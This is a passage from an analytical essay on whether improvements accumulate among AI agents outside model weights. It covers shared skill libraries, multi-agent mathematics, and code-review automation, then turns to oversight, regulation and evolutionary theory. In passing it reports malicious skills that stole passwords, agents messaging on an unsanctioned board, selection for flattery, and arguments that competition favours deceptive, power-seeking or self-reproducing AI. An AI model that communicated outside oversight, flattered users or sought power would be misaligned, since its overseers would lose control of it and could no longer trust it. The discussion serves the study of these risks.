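| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies | Resources, for one model of three | Partly, since payoffs depend on the other players | None |
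| Pilgrim and colleagues | Reworded instructions | Accuracy, in one of two markets | Yes, correct answers | None, but a control with random removal |

Without a single-agent baseline, researchers can easily credit interaction with gains that come from extra attempts. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) addresses this by giving each agent a single token budget for both acting and social learning, which involves choosing another agent and interpreting its skill. The agents did build on each other's skills, but populations that managed their own social learning did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. In the shop, ten agents sharing a library might therefore achieve no more than ten working alone for the same money.

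Groups have an advantage when no member has all the relevant information. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gave each of the four agents in a group some shared facts and some private ones, then compared the group with as many independent agents as the same budget allowed. The independent agents counted as successful if any of them found the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group scored 0.15 below the independent agents before training. It scored 0.06 above them after one generation of training and 0.23 above after five. But the training changed the models' weights, and the test used tasks that had already guided the training. Each independent agent also held only a quarter of the private facts, so the group's lead measures how well its members pooled what they knew.

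Inheritance can also give an agent something it couldn't have produced alone, which is closer to human cumulative culture. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that were unable to construct one themselves. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. Learning an inherited language demonstrates transmission, but cumulative evolution would also need later speakers to improve the language.

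## What deployed systems and their institutions show

In the population experiments, researchers decided which agents could read each other's texts and what counted as success. Nobody makes these decisions for deployed systems as a whole. Companies, volunteers and sometimes the agents themselves maintain the shared material, and each collection has its own rules for what to add and what to keep.

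### Who looks after the shared material

| Artefact | Who maintains it | What admits an entry | What removes or replaces it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool protocol | A standards group | Maintainers accept a proposed change | A new version of the specification | Anyone who connects tools to agents |
| Public skill registry | The site's operator keeps the list, authors keep the skills | The author's submission or an automatic search | The author deletes the skill or the operator delists it | Anyone who installs a skill |
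| Project instruction file | The project's developers, sometimes with an agent | An approved edit | A later edit | Every later session on the project |
| Code repository | The project's developers | A reviewer or an automatic rule approves a change | A later change or a reversal | Users and later contributors |
| Test suite | The same developers | An approved change, often along with the code it tests | Somebody rewrites or deletes the test | Whoever changes the code next |
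| Review rules | The project's owners or managers | Their decision | Their decision | Users, who meet fewer faults |

The best-known tool protocol is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and handed to a foundation in December 2025. Any program that follows the specification can offer a tool without permission, so the protocol screens tools for format but not for quality. Zhou and colleagues point out that such standards help tools and agents work together but also restrict how developers can package a capability.

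Instruction files are more local, and *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on them. Most of these files describe how a project works and seldom set requirements for security or speed, and developers revise them in small edits. In one study the paper cites, agents with such a file completed about as many tasks as agents without one but used less time and fewer tokens.

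Tests are the strictest of these filters because a program applies them the same way to every change. But if the shop's agent writes both the refund code and its test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Skills that spread by copying

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025. Nine months later, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The true number is higher because their search missed private and inactive repositories. Of these files, 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection, which left 1,877,981 different texts. Copies were much rarer among the 1,434,046 skills that researchers downloaded through a registry called SkillsMP for *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). Only 0.52% of those records were identical to another,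 perhaps because the registry had already removed most duplicates.

SkillsMP lists whatever skill files it finds on GitHub, while another registry, skills.sh, lists only skills that a developer has added with a command. Neither rule requires a skill to work. Removal also has little to do with quality. In March 2026, Gao and colleagues tried to download the 19,830 skills that had at least 20 installs on skills.sh, but 1,367 had disappeared because their owners had deleted the repositories or made them private.

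Some published skills are malicious. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites an audit that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 in seven registries, or about 0.4%. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Skills written in good faith can also fail, for instance because the author assumed other computers were set up like their own, or because the description is too vague for an agent to identify when the skill applies.

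Download counts are a weak substitute for testing because they don't show whether a skill helps in a particular project. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports that a public copy of the skills.sh list held 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers, of which 58,311 remained after the researchers excluded those with fewer than ten downloads a week. The gains on SkillsBench came from carefully chosen skills. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a separate test on software repositories, in which published skills brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse because they conflicted with the project's own conventions.

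To find out what happens to a skill after somebody adopts it, Gao and colleagues compared 18,463 skills from skills.sh with 23,199 skills in 5,876 ordinary software projects. They looked for pairs with the same name and then measured how much text the two files shared:

sim(A, B) = 2 × |LCS(A, B)| / (|A| + |B|)

|A| and |B| are the lengths of the files in characters, and LCS is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order. Identical files score 1. Gao and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.1 as reuse, and when they checked 30 pairs just above that line by hand, 28 were genuine.

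The study found 3,709 reused skills, about 16% of those in the projects. In 70.3% of the pairs of original and copy, the files were at least 99% alike, and developers never modified 53% of the skills after adopting them. Projects rarely adopted later improvements to the original. When developers did change a skill, they mostly added to it, as the agents in *SkillZip* had done. The method probably overstates how much of the reuse is plain copying, because it can't match a renamed or thoroughly rewritten skill to its source.

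Copying a skill exactly doesn't by itself make improvements accumulate across everyone who uses it. If a thousand shops install the same payment skill and one adds a rule about refunds, the other 999 keep the old version until they discover the problem themselves. Developers of shared code solved this long ago by sending corrections back to the original project, whose maintainers decide what to accept. Gao and colleagues recommend that registries help authors consolidate knowledge they now write down separately. Until that happens, growth in the number of skill files mostly reflects wider use of the format.

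### Ten thousand agents and a proof

The most striking claim for sharing among deployed agents concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a flow that breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the forms of solution the institute accepts.

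OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They also worked on easier problems, including a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours.

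Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 270 each for a group of that size. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

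The proof has passed the formal check, which according to Scientific American all but guarantees that it is correct. Quanta Magazine also reports that the check gives mathematicians confidence, but leaves open whether the result will survive further scrutiny. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the institute's problem, since a computer can verify a proof of a slightly different claim. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls the result a "proposed resolution". OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

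Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge had used a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but acknowledges that the rumour turned out to be about them and recognises their priority on a version of the Euler problem with an outside force.

One step in this story looks like accumulation. The agents solved an easier problem, staff kept the solution, and other agents started from it. Nobody knows how much that step contributed, because OpenAI describes no run without it. The model was new and unusually strong, and its weights changed during the work. With ten thousand agents making attempts, one might also have succeeded without reading the others' messages. Staff chose which problem to pursue and which insights to pass on, and the rumour may have encouraged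 them to persist. As far as OpenAI's account shows, Lean was used at the end to verify the result, not to select among the ideas that led there.

To isolate the effect of sharing, OpenAI would have to compare agents that can't communicate, agents that exchange messages, and agents that also receive earlier results, using the same version of the model and the same number of tokens in each condition. It would need to repeat each condition on several problems, because a single success or failure could be luck. Runs on prize problems cost millions of dollars each, so nobody is likely to do this with them. The Euler problem, which took 100 agents two days, is closer to a feasible size, but it can't be used to test a model that has been exposed to the published solution.

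### A company that doubled its pull requests

Most software has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge whether a change is good enough. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it makes it part of that code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

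Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate the part due to the tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using Cursor or Claude Code. Their basic model is

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool, Post is 1 after the announcement of the goal, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. The estimate for β₁ was 0.354, which corresponds to about 42% more pull requests, since e^0.354 is about 1.42.

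Stricter comparisons gave smaller estimates. Comparing developers only with colleagues in the same month reduced the estimate to about 22%. Two methods whose only controls were developers who had not yet started gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues prefer a model in which the effect grows with a developer's accumulated AI-written code. At April 2026 usage levels, this model gives output of 1.46 times the earlier level.

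He and colleagues consider the direction of the effect well supported but its size uncertain. Developers decided when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a productive developer accumulates AI-written code faster. The company also set no spending limit. Its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

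Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. About 65 of them received a written human comment, up from 39, so reviewers probably taught the organisation more than before, even though the percentage with comments fell. But about 99 had no human review at all, up from 11. If review at the shop were spread this thinly, its reviewer would still write rules like the one about refunds, but she would never look at a third of the code.

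The available quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, although they needed no more rounds of revision. In contrast, research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, which may explain the difference.

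Human review therefore limited the company's output only until the company changed the rules. Whether that was wise depends on how good the automated reviewers are. Lo and Zhao describe the danger in a mathematical model. A population divides itself between two actions, and it grows fastest when the share that takes the first action equals the probability p that this action pays off. If an evaluator wrongly rewards a share q instead, the population settles at q and keeps losing growth at a rate of

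p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the loss is about 9% per generation. Trying more variants in each generation doesn't reduce this loss and only makes the population reach the wrong answer sooner. A company whose automated reviewer overlooks a class of faults would face a similar problem if it simply added more agents.

### From written code to released software

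Results from one company can't show whether faster coding leads to more finished software elsewhere. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools unnoticed. They compared each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after.

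The table gives the effects in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software made available to users. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work on a task alone.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
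| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

Demirer and colleagues sum each row to get their headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The sums combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the others in 2025. The figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. If the commits figure leaves them out too, the fair comparison is about 145% more commits against 30% more releases, which is still a large gap. Nearly all of the 20% increase in releases for interactive agents seems to come from Claude Code users, whose releases rose by 29%. The estimates for the other two products were close to zero, with wide margins of error.

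Developers often adopt a tool when they are busy, which could inflate all these numbers. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan showed no lasting increase in commits, while developers who adopted Docker, a program for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%. So busy periods can't explain most of the effect on commits. The study covers only public projects, and its estimate for releases covers only developers who had made a release shortly before.

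Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. Economists describe how far one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In its simplest form, with code x and human effort h both measured relative to their earlier levels, output is

Y = [s·x^ρ + (1 − s)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and s is the share of costs that went into writing code. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If coding was half the cost and human effort stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Their own model chains several such stages, and each of them absorbs part of the gain.

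They fitted σ to the shrinking effects in the table, so the estimate can't independently confirm that people are the cause. The extra code could also be worth less, for example if agents write in fifty lines what a person would write in ten. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps didn't, which fits either explanation. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI doesn't yet do well. Better models could remove those bottlenecks, but a shortage of reviewers or customers would remain.

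The two studies disagree about why the benefit grows over time. He and colleagues link it to accumulated use. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect levelled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They credit the models rather than learning. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes but couldn't, because a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Neither study tracked skills, notes or instruction files, and the models changed during both. The studies therefore can't show whether anything outside the weights accumulated, but they show how little of a gain in coding may reach users.

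### Oversight when capability grows after release

Regulators and cautious customers usually want to know what a system can do before relying on it, but a test result can be out of date within months. Even if the weights stay the same, the system's owner may change the harness, connect new tools or build up a library. Some additions are unplanned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board.

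Developers who test a model before release can still hold it back. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A good test also anticipates later additions. Testers learn more about what the model could do in the coming months if they give it a strong harness, expert-written skills and a large budget than if they test it alone. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gains suggest how wide a safety margin might have to be, although their figures are old. However, testers cannot try out skills that nobody has written yet or a company's private data.

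Repeated tests of the whole system can catch such additions, because they cover the files, tools and permissions that people use. They can also reveal decline, such as stale notes or a reviewer who no longer reads the code. But there are too many systems to test them all regularly. Skill files alone are in hundreds of thousands of public repositories, and a model's developer has no right to inspect most customers' private ones. Small tests are also unreliable, as Liu and Han's reruns showed. It would be more practical to repeat a test when something important changes, such as a new model version, access to payments, or permission to merge code without review.

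Legal thresholds based on training compute have a different purpose, which is to quickly identify a small number of companies for closer attention. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before they start, and it is hard to hide and easy to check.

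According to the Act's recitals, the count covers computation that improves the model before deployment, so a better harness or a year's worth of skills adds nothing to it. On SkillsBench, a weaker model with skills outperformed stronger ones without them, so two systems on opposite sides of a compute threshold could be equally capable. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. It can also change the threshold as technology develops, but both routes depend on somebody noticing the capability first.

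The Act has separate rules for whole systems, which depend on how the system is used. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to monitor them after release and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system continues to learn. The Act doesn't define learning in terms of weights, so a growing memory might fall under this rule. The shop's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have no duty under these rules to test it again even if its library grows for a year, and the model's provider may never hear about the growth.

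The three approaches work best in sequence. A compute threshold can decide which developers must test thoroughly, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. Tests before release can then establish what a model does with the best additions available at the time. After release, the people who add tools, skills or permissions know most about what has changed, so a duty to retest after major changes would have to fall partly on them. Deciding which changes are major is the hardest part. One new permission is easy to spot, but three hundred small edits to a skill library may matter more, even though no single edit would trigger a test.

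## Where the comparisons fail for systems that do not reproduce

A skill library that changes through hundreds of small edits somewhat resembles a species that changes through many small mutations, and some researchers take the comparison literally. This matters because natural selection is the best-understood way for small improvements to add up without anyone planning the result. If AI systems undergo it, they may gain both abilities and unwanted traits, whatever their makers intend. Otherwise, researchers need to check each part of a theory about creatures that are born, learn and die before applying it to a skill library.

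### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity), and some members leave more offspring than others because of their traits (differential reproduction). The conditions don't require genes, so they could apply to anything that reproduces. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), calls a collection that meets them a Darwinian population. He treats this as a matter of degree, with marginal cases where offspring resemble their parents only loosely or where reproductive success is mostly luck.

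Vallinder and Hughes use a looser version for culture, in which ideas vary, pass from one individual to another, and spread to different extents. Agents can meet these conditions without reproducing, because only the ideas need to be passed on. Whether the comparison holds for AI therefore depends on whether one applies it to the agents or to their ideas.

| Candidate | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction |
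|---|---|---|---|
| A running agent | Yes, through tasks, instructions and chance | Only through the files it leaves | Rarely, since people start new sessions whatever the last one achieved |
| A model version | Yes | Yes, through reused weights and training data | Weak, since there are few versions and many have one successor or none |
| A skill | Yes, though many copies stay unedited | Yes, almost exact | Yes, since people copy some skills far more than others |
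| A company's product line | Yes | Yes, later products keep earlier features | Not usually, since a successful line grows instead of multiplying |

Two sessions of the shop's agent resemble each other because both load the same weights, not because one produced the other. If the earlier session leaves a note that later sessions copy, only the note has descendants. An AI system that copied itself onto new machines and kept running there would, by contrast, reproduce in the full sense.

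Model versions have clear ancestry but form a very small population. Models whose weights anyone can download come closer to Lewontin's conditions, because people train copies further and popular models end up with many derivatives. Skills fit these conditions best of the four, but a skill may spread because its description is attractive, in which case selection favours good descriptions rather than good procedures.

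*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) argues that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, and product lines fail the third condition for the same reason. A shop that doubles its sales is still one shop. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks AI could change this. If the shop opened a branch in another town by copying its agent's files and hiring new staff to work with them, the branch would inherit the parent's routines, and competition could favour the shops that most reliably produced such branches. Rainey expects these businesses would then choose and keep people partly for their willingness to follow the AI's routines. Franchise chains already do something similar with printed manuals, so AI would make an existing exception more common.

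### The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

Vallinder and Hughes claim that a population of language-model agents meets all three conditions. Agents vary because they run on different models and have different instructions. Traits pass from an earlier model to a later one, or from agent to agent through the context window. Users and companies favour the agents that do their tasks better. In their donor game, the break between generations represents either users replacing a disappointing agent or providers changing its instructions or model. They admit that real replacements don't happen all at once.

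They also note that intelligent agents often design and select what spreads in culture, whereas genetic selection is typically blind. This difference is central to a dispute about what kind of AI systems competition will produce. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection and still work more like domestication. Breeders choose animals for traits they want, such as docility, so selfish traits need not win. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

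Boudry and Friederich seem right about current systems, since people decide which models to train and deploy. But domestication isn't automatically safe. Breeders who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and a company that selects agents by user ratings may get flattery along with helpfulness. This dispute about which traits will spread doesn't affect whether improvements can accumulate, because they can build on each other as well under a breeder as under blind selection.

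### Copying, death and childhood

Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, argues that human social life is organised around limits that machines lack. People die, and whatever they never taught or wrote down is lost. Newcomers arrive ignorant, so each generation has to teach the next. Programmers have simulated death for decades, but Liu replies that an operator can always reverse it by restoring a saved copy. Liu's test for such a limit is whether anyone outside the system can exempt a member from it.

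Liu simulated a population of simple learning programs, not language models, that adjusted a string of binary digits to match a hidden target. In one condition, when a learner died, its successor received a perfect copy of its skill. In another, the skill was lost, and the successor could read only what earlier learners had put in a limited external store. Liu then gave each store to untrained newcomers to see how much knowledge it held.

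| When a learner dies | Skill of the learners | Skill of newcomers given only the store |
|---|---|---|
| Its successor copies the skill | about 0.93 | about 0.50 (chance) |
| The skill vanishes | about 0.92 | about 0.93 |

Liu concludes that only a population that loses its members' skills produces culture. But the study's design produced this contrast, because learners in the copying condition never wrote anything down. In another version, where writing was a trait that could evolve but carried a penalty, the difference between the conditions largely disappeared. Writing had a modest advantage under loss at one level of difficulty and none at a neighbouring level. Newcomers could relearn the skill within their own lifetimes, so a record gave them little lasting benefit. Liu reports this result and makes the narrower claim that loss makes records necessary but does not cause them to appear.

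Liu also treats perfect copying as the normal case for machines. This is true of weights, but not of what a frozen model works out during a session. The shop's agent is therefore closer to Liu's condition with loss, and what it works out has to be passed on when the session ends, much as knowledge has to be passed on when someone dies. The need is less strict because a company can store the whole session, and in the handoff experiments an agent that read the full record did about as well as one that had done the earlier work itself. The lack of death is therefore a weak objection to claims about accumulation. It doesn't rule out natural selection either, because Lewontin's conditions require unequal reproduction but not death.

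Near-exact copying reduces the risk of loss, but it also removes a source of variation that natural selection could use. In Liu's simulation with copying, the correlation between a parent's standing and its offspring's was about 1.0, compared with about 0.39 for titled European families and 0.05 for mathematicians and their doctoral students. The simulated figure mostly reflects perfect copying, but the human figures show how much people lose or change even where rank is hereditary. Some of those changes are useful. In Henrich's model, progress comes from the occasional learner who surpasses the teacher, whereas a skill file never improves through a copying error. Accumulation can continue only if someone keeps revising the files.

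A model also has no childhood, the years that people spend rebuilding what adults already know. Liu borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that newcomers can begin something new because they don't already share everyone's assumptions. Liu writes that a successor model "inherits rather than arrives". Liu's experiments measure skill and its transmission, not originality, so the claim that machine populations will produce less novelty remains a conjecture. The shop could test it at little expense by running some sessions without the notes and checking whether those agents find better procedures. If they do, the lack of a childhood would limit how far the library can improve, but it wouldn't stop earlier improvements from building on each other.

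### Cumulative change without selection

Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, go further and argue that culture accumulates without natural selection. They start from the puzzle Darwin had to solve, which is how organisms adapt over many generations even though the traits they acquire in life are lost when they die. For example, a woman's tattoo doesn't appear on her children (Gabora, 2024, *How Does Culture Evolve?*).

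Gabora and Steel trace this loss to a code that organisms use in two ways. Cells interpret the code to build a body, and they copy it without interpreting it to make eggs and sperm, which protects the code from what happens to the body. They see no such code in culture, so the puzzle doesn't arise there. Once people had put handles on cups, later cups could have them too.

A skill file is a good test of this argument because it has both uses. A program can copy it without interpreting it, and an agent interprets it to carry out a task. But the agent can also write what it learns into the file, and others can then copy the revised text. The file therefore passes on acquired traits, so it isn't Darwinian by Gabora and Steel's standard.

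They call their alternative Self-Other Reorganisation, and they use a mathematical model to show that it is possible. A group starts with identical members. One member meets something new in its surroundings and makes a useful product, which the others take up. Another member then improves it, and so on. No member is born, dies or loses out. If products spread much faster than new ones appear, the members stay almost identical, so selection has nothing to act on.

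In the model, each invention either starts a new product line or improves the latest version in one of the existing lines, and all of these options are equally likely. Suppose 100 members make two inventions each. If they share everything, the first line takes one invention, the second takes two more on average, the third three, and so on. After 200 inventions, the group has about 20 lines, averaging ten versions each. If they share nothing, the typical member has products with only one or two versions. In general, the complexity of the most developed products grows at least as fast as the square root of the group's size when members share, but only as fast as its logarithm when they don't.

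In the model, every new product is an improvement. Real agents also produce bad notes and faulty skills, and Zhuang's population of models got worse when the researchers removed checking. So in practice, a system that accumulates improvements probably needs someone or something to reject failures. Gabora and Steel distinguish this everyday choosing from natural selection, in which some lineages reproduce more than others. When the shop's reviewer sends back a bad version of the payment skill, she is choosing in the everyday sense, which doesn't require a population of competing skills.

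Their broader account is harder to apply to AI than the arithmetic of shared inventions, which requires only that later work can start from earlier products. They hold that culture evolves through changes in minds, which reorganise and maintain themselves, and they consider an optimisation program's output adaptive only because it benefits people. A frozen model doesn't reorganise itself, so this part of the account describes the shop's staff better than its agent.

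Gabora also argues that Darwin's theory applies only to the extent that variation is random. When people invent something deliberately, the thinking behind it explains the improvement, and later selection explains less. This condition is stricter than Lewontin's three, which don't specify where variation comes from. A defender of natural selection could accept that invention is directed and still point to selection among the results. Even so, Gabora's argument gives a reason to measure how much of a skill's improvement comes from well-aimed edits and how much from discarding bad versions.

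### Artefacts as the things that evolve

One reply to Gabora is that people copy and select artefacts, whatever happens in their minds. Gabora and Steel object that a painting doesn't copy itself. This objection doesn't defeat the reply, because viruses evolve even though they rely on their hosts' cells to copy them.

Gabora's better objection is that the visible features of artefacts can be a poor guide to their ancestry. She reports that a method which also considered meaning and use agreed better with known places and dates, both for Baltic psalteries, a family of stringed instruments, and for prehistoric projectile points. Version histories solve much of this problem for skills. However, an agent can read one skill and write another that uses the same idea in different words, and comparing the texts would miss the connection.

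Public skills come close to a Darwinian population, since people copy them widely and some have far more descendants than others, though Gao and colleagues found that about half of the copies never change. The shop, by contrast, has only one current payment skill, with no rivals or descendants, and it improves because the agent and the reviewer keep revising it. The reply therefore succeeds for public skills but doesn't explain the clearest case of accumulation, in which a single artefact improves without belonging to a Darwinian population. Even where artefacts do form such a population, that doesn't show that they get better at their tasks.

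### Persistence without descent

Rainey's paper on evolutionary transitions in individuality describes this second case. In these transitions, separate things become parts of something new that reproduces as a whole. For instance, two ancient microbes joined to form the kind of cell that animals and plants are made of. Biologists usually study transitions that join independent lineages. Rainey asks whether a lineage could also produce the new part itself, in what he calls an autogenic transition.

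In his precedents, things that arise within a lineage meet different fates. A duplicated gene usually remains part of the organism. A transmissible cancer, like the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, begins as an animal's own cells and becomes a separate lineage that evolves at its host's expense. AI also began as a human product, and Rainey describes three routes it might take:

- Powerful AI systems persist and influence human affairs without reproducing.
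- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people, as some species do with each other.
- Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used, so that the human and the AI have offspring as a pair.

Rainey calls the first route "persistence without descent" and thinks current language models broadly fit it. Developers retrain a model on what it and its users have produced, keep what works and build it into the next version. He compares this with Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive traits their parents acquired during life. He accepts that modifications can accumulate this way without reproduction. Such systems can still affect human evolution by changing who does well. In a borderline case, institutions might let people have children only together with a particular AI system. Even then, Rainey would not count the human and the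 AI as one evolving individual, because the combination has no offspring of its own.

The other two routes could produce such an individual, and Rainey warns that people would not necessarily control it. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the cell's source of energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey admits that his analysis of humans and AI is speculative. His description of the first route is the useful part for understanding accumulation outside the model. He is describing retraining, which changes the weights, but the shop's files also persist and improve without reproducing.

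### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao, whose model shows how a faulty evaluator can mislead a population, also use it to compare selection with learning and deliberate search. They imagine a large lineage of organisms that reproduce asexually. In each generation every member takes action a or action b. With probability p, a is the right choice for everyone, and otherwise b is. Members that chose correctly have m offspring, and the rest have none. If a share f of the lineage takes action a, it grows by a factor of either mf or m(1 − f). Growth compounds over generations, so Lo and Zhao average its logarithm:

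I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is largest when f = p. A lineage whose members all choose a grows fastest for a while, then dies out the first time b is right. The growth lost by any other f is the growth regret,

R(f) = I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is also the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5,

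R = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.1532 ≈ 0.082 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The lineage typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could, so after ten generations it is less than half the size it could have been.

Suppose the environment changes, so that the best behaviour moves from p_old to p_new. Only a few members already behave in the new way. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms by how quickly regret shrinks in the long run.

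| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Nobody changes, but the better-suited lineage leaves more offspring | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | The others also close a fraction λ of their remaining gap and pass this on | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | They first try n variants and keep the best, then learn as above | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G |

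Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. G is the average gain from search, E[−ln(1 − ρU*)], where ρ is the largest share of the gap that one variant can close and U* is the highest of n random draws between 0 and 1.

Search always adds to learning, so agent-directed adaptation is faster than Lamarckian. Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

For a move from 0.5 to 0.7, Δ is 0.082, so learning must close more than about 7.9% of the remaining gap in each generation. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour moves from 0.4 to 0.6, one member in 10,000 is already adapted, λ is 0.1, and a variant can close at most half the gap. Cutting regret to 1% of its initial level took an average of 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning added, and 6.2 with learning and one variant per generation. Twenty variants reduced the average only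 to about 3.7.

The condition matters because slow learning can be worse than none. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone. Learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens the better-suited lineage's advantage before that lineage can take over.

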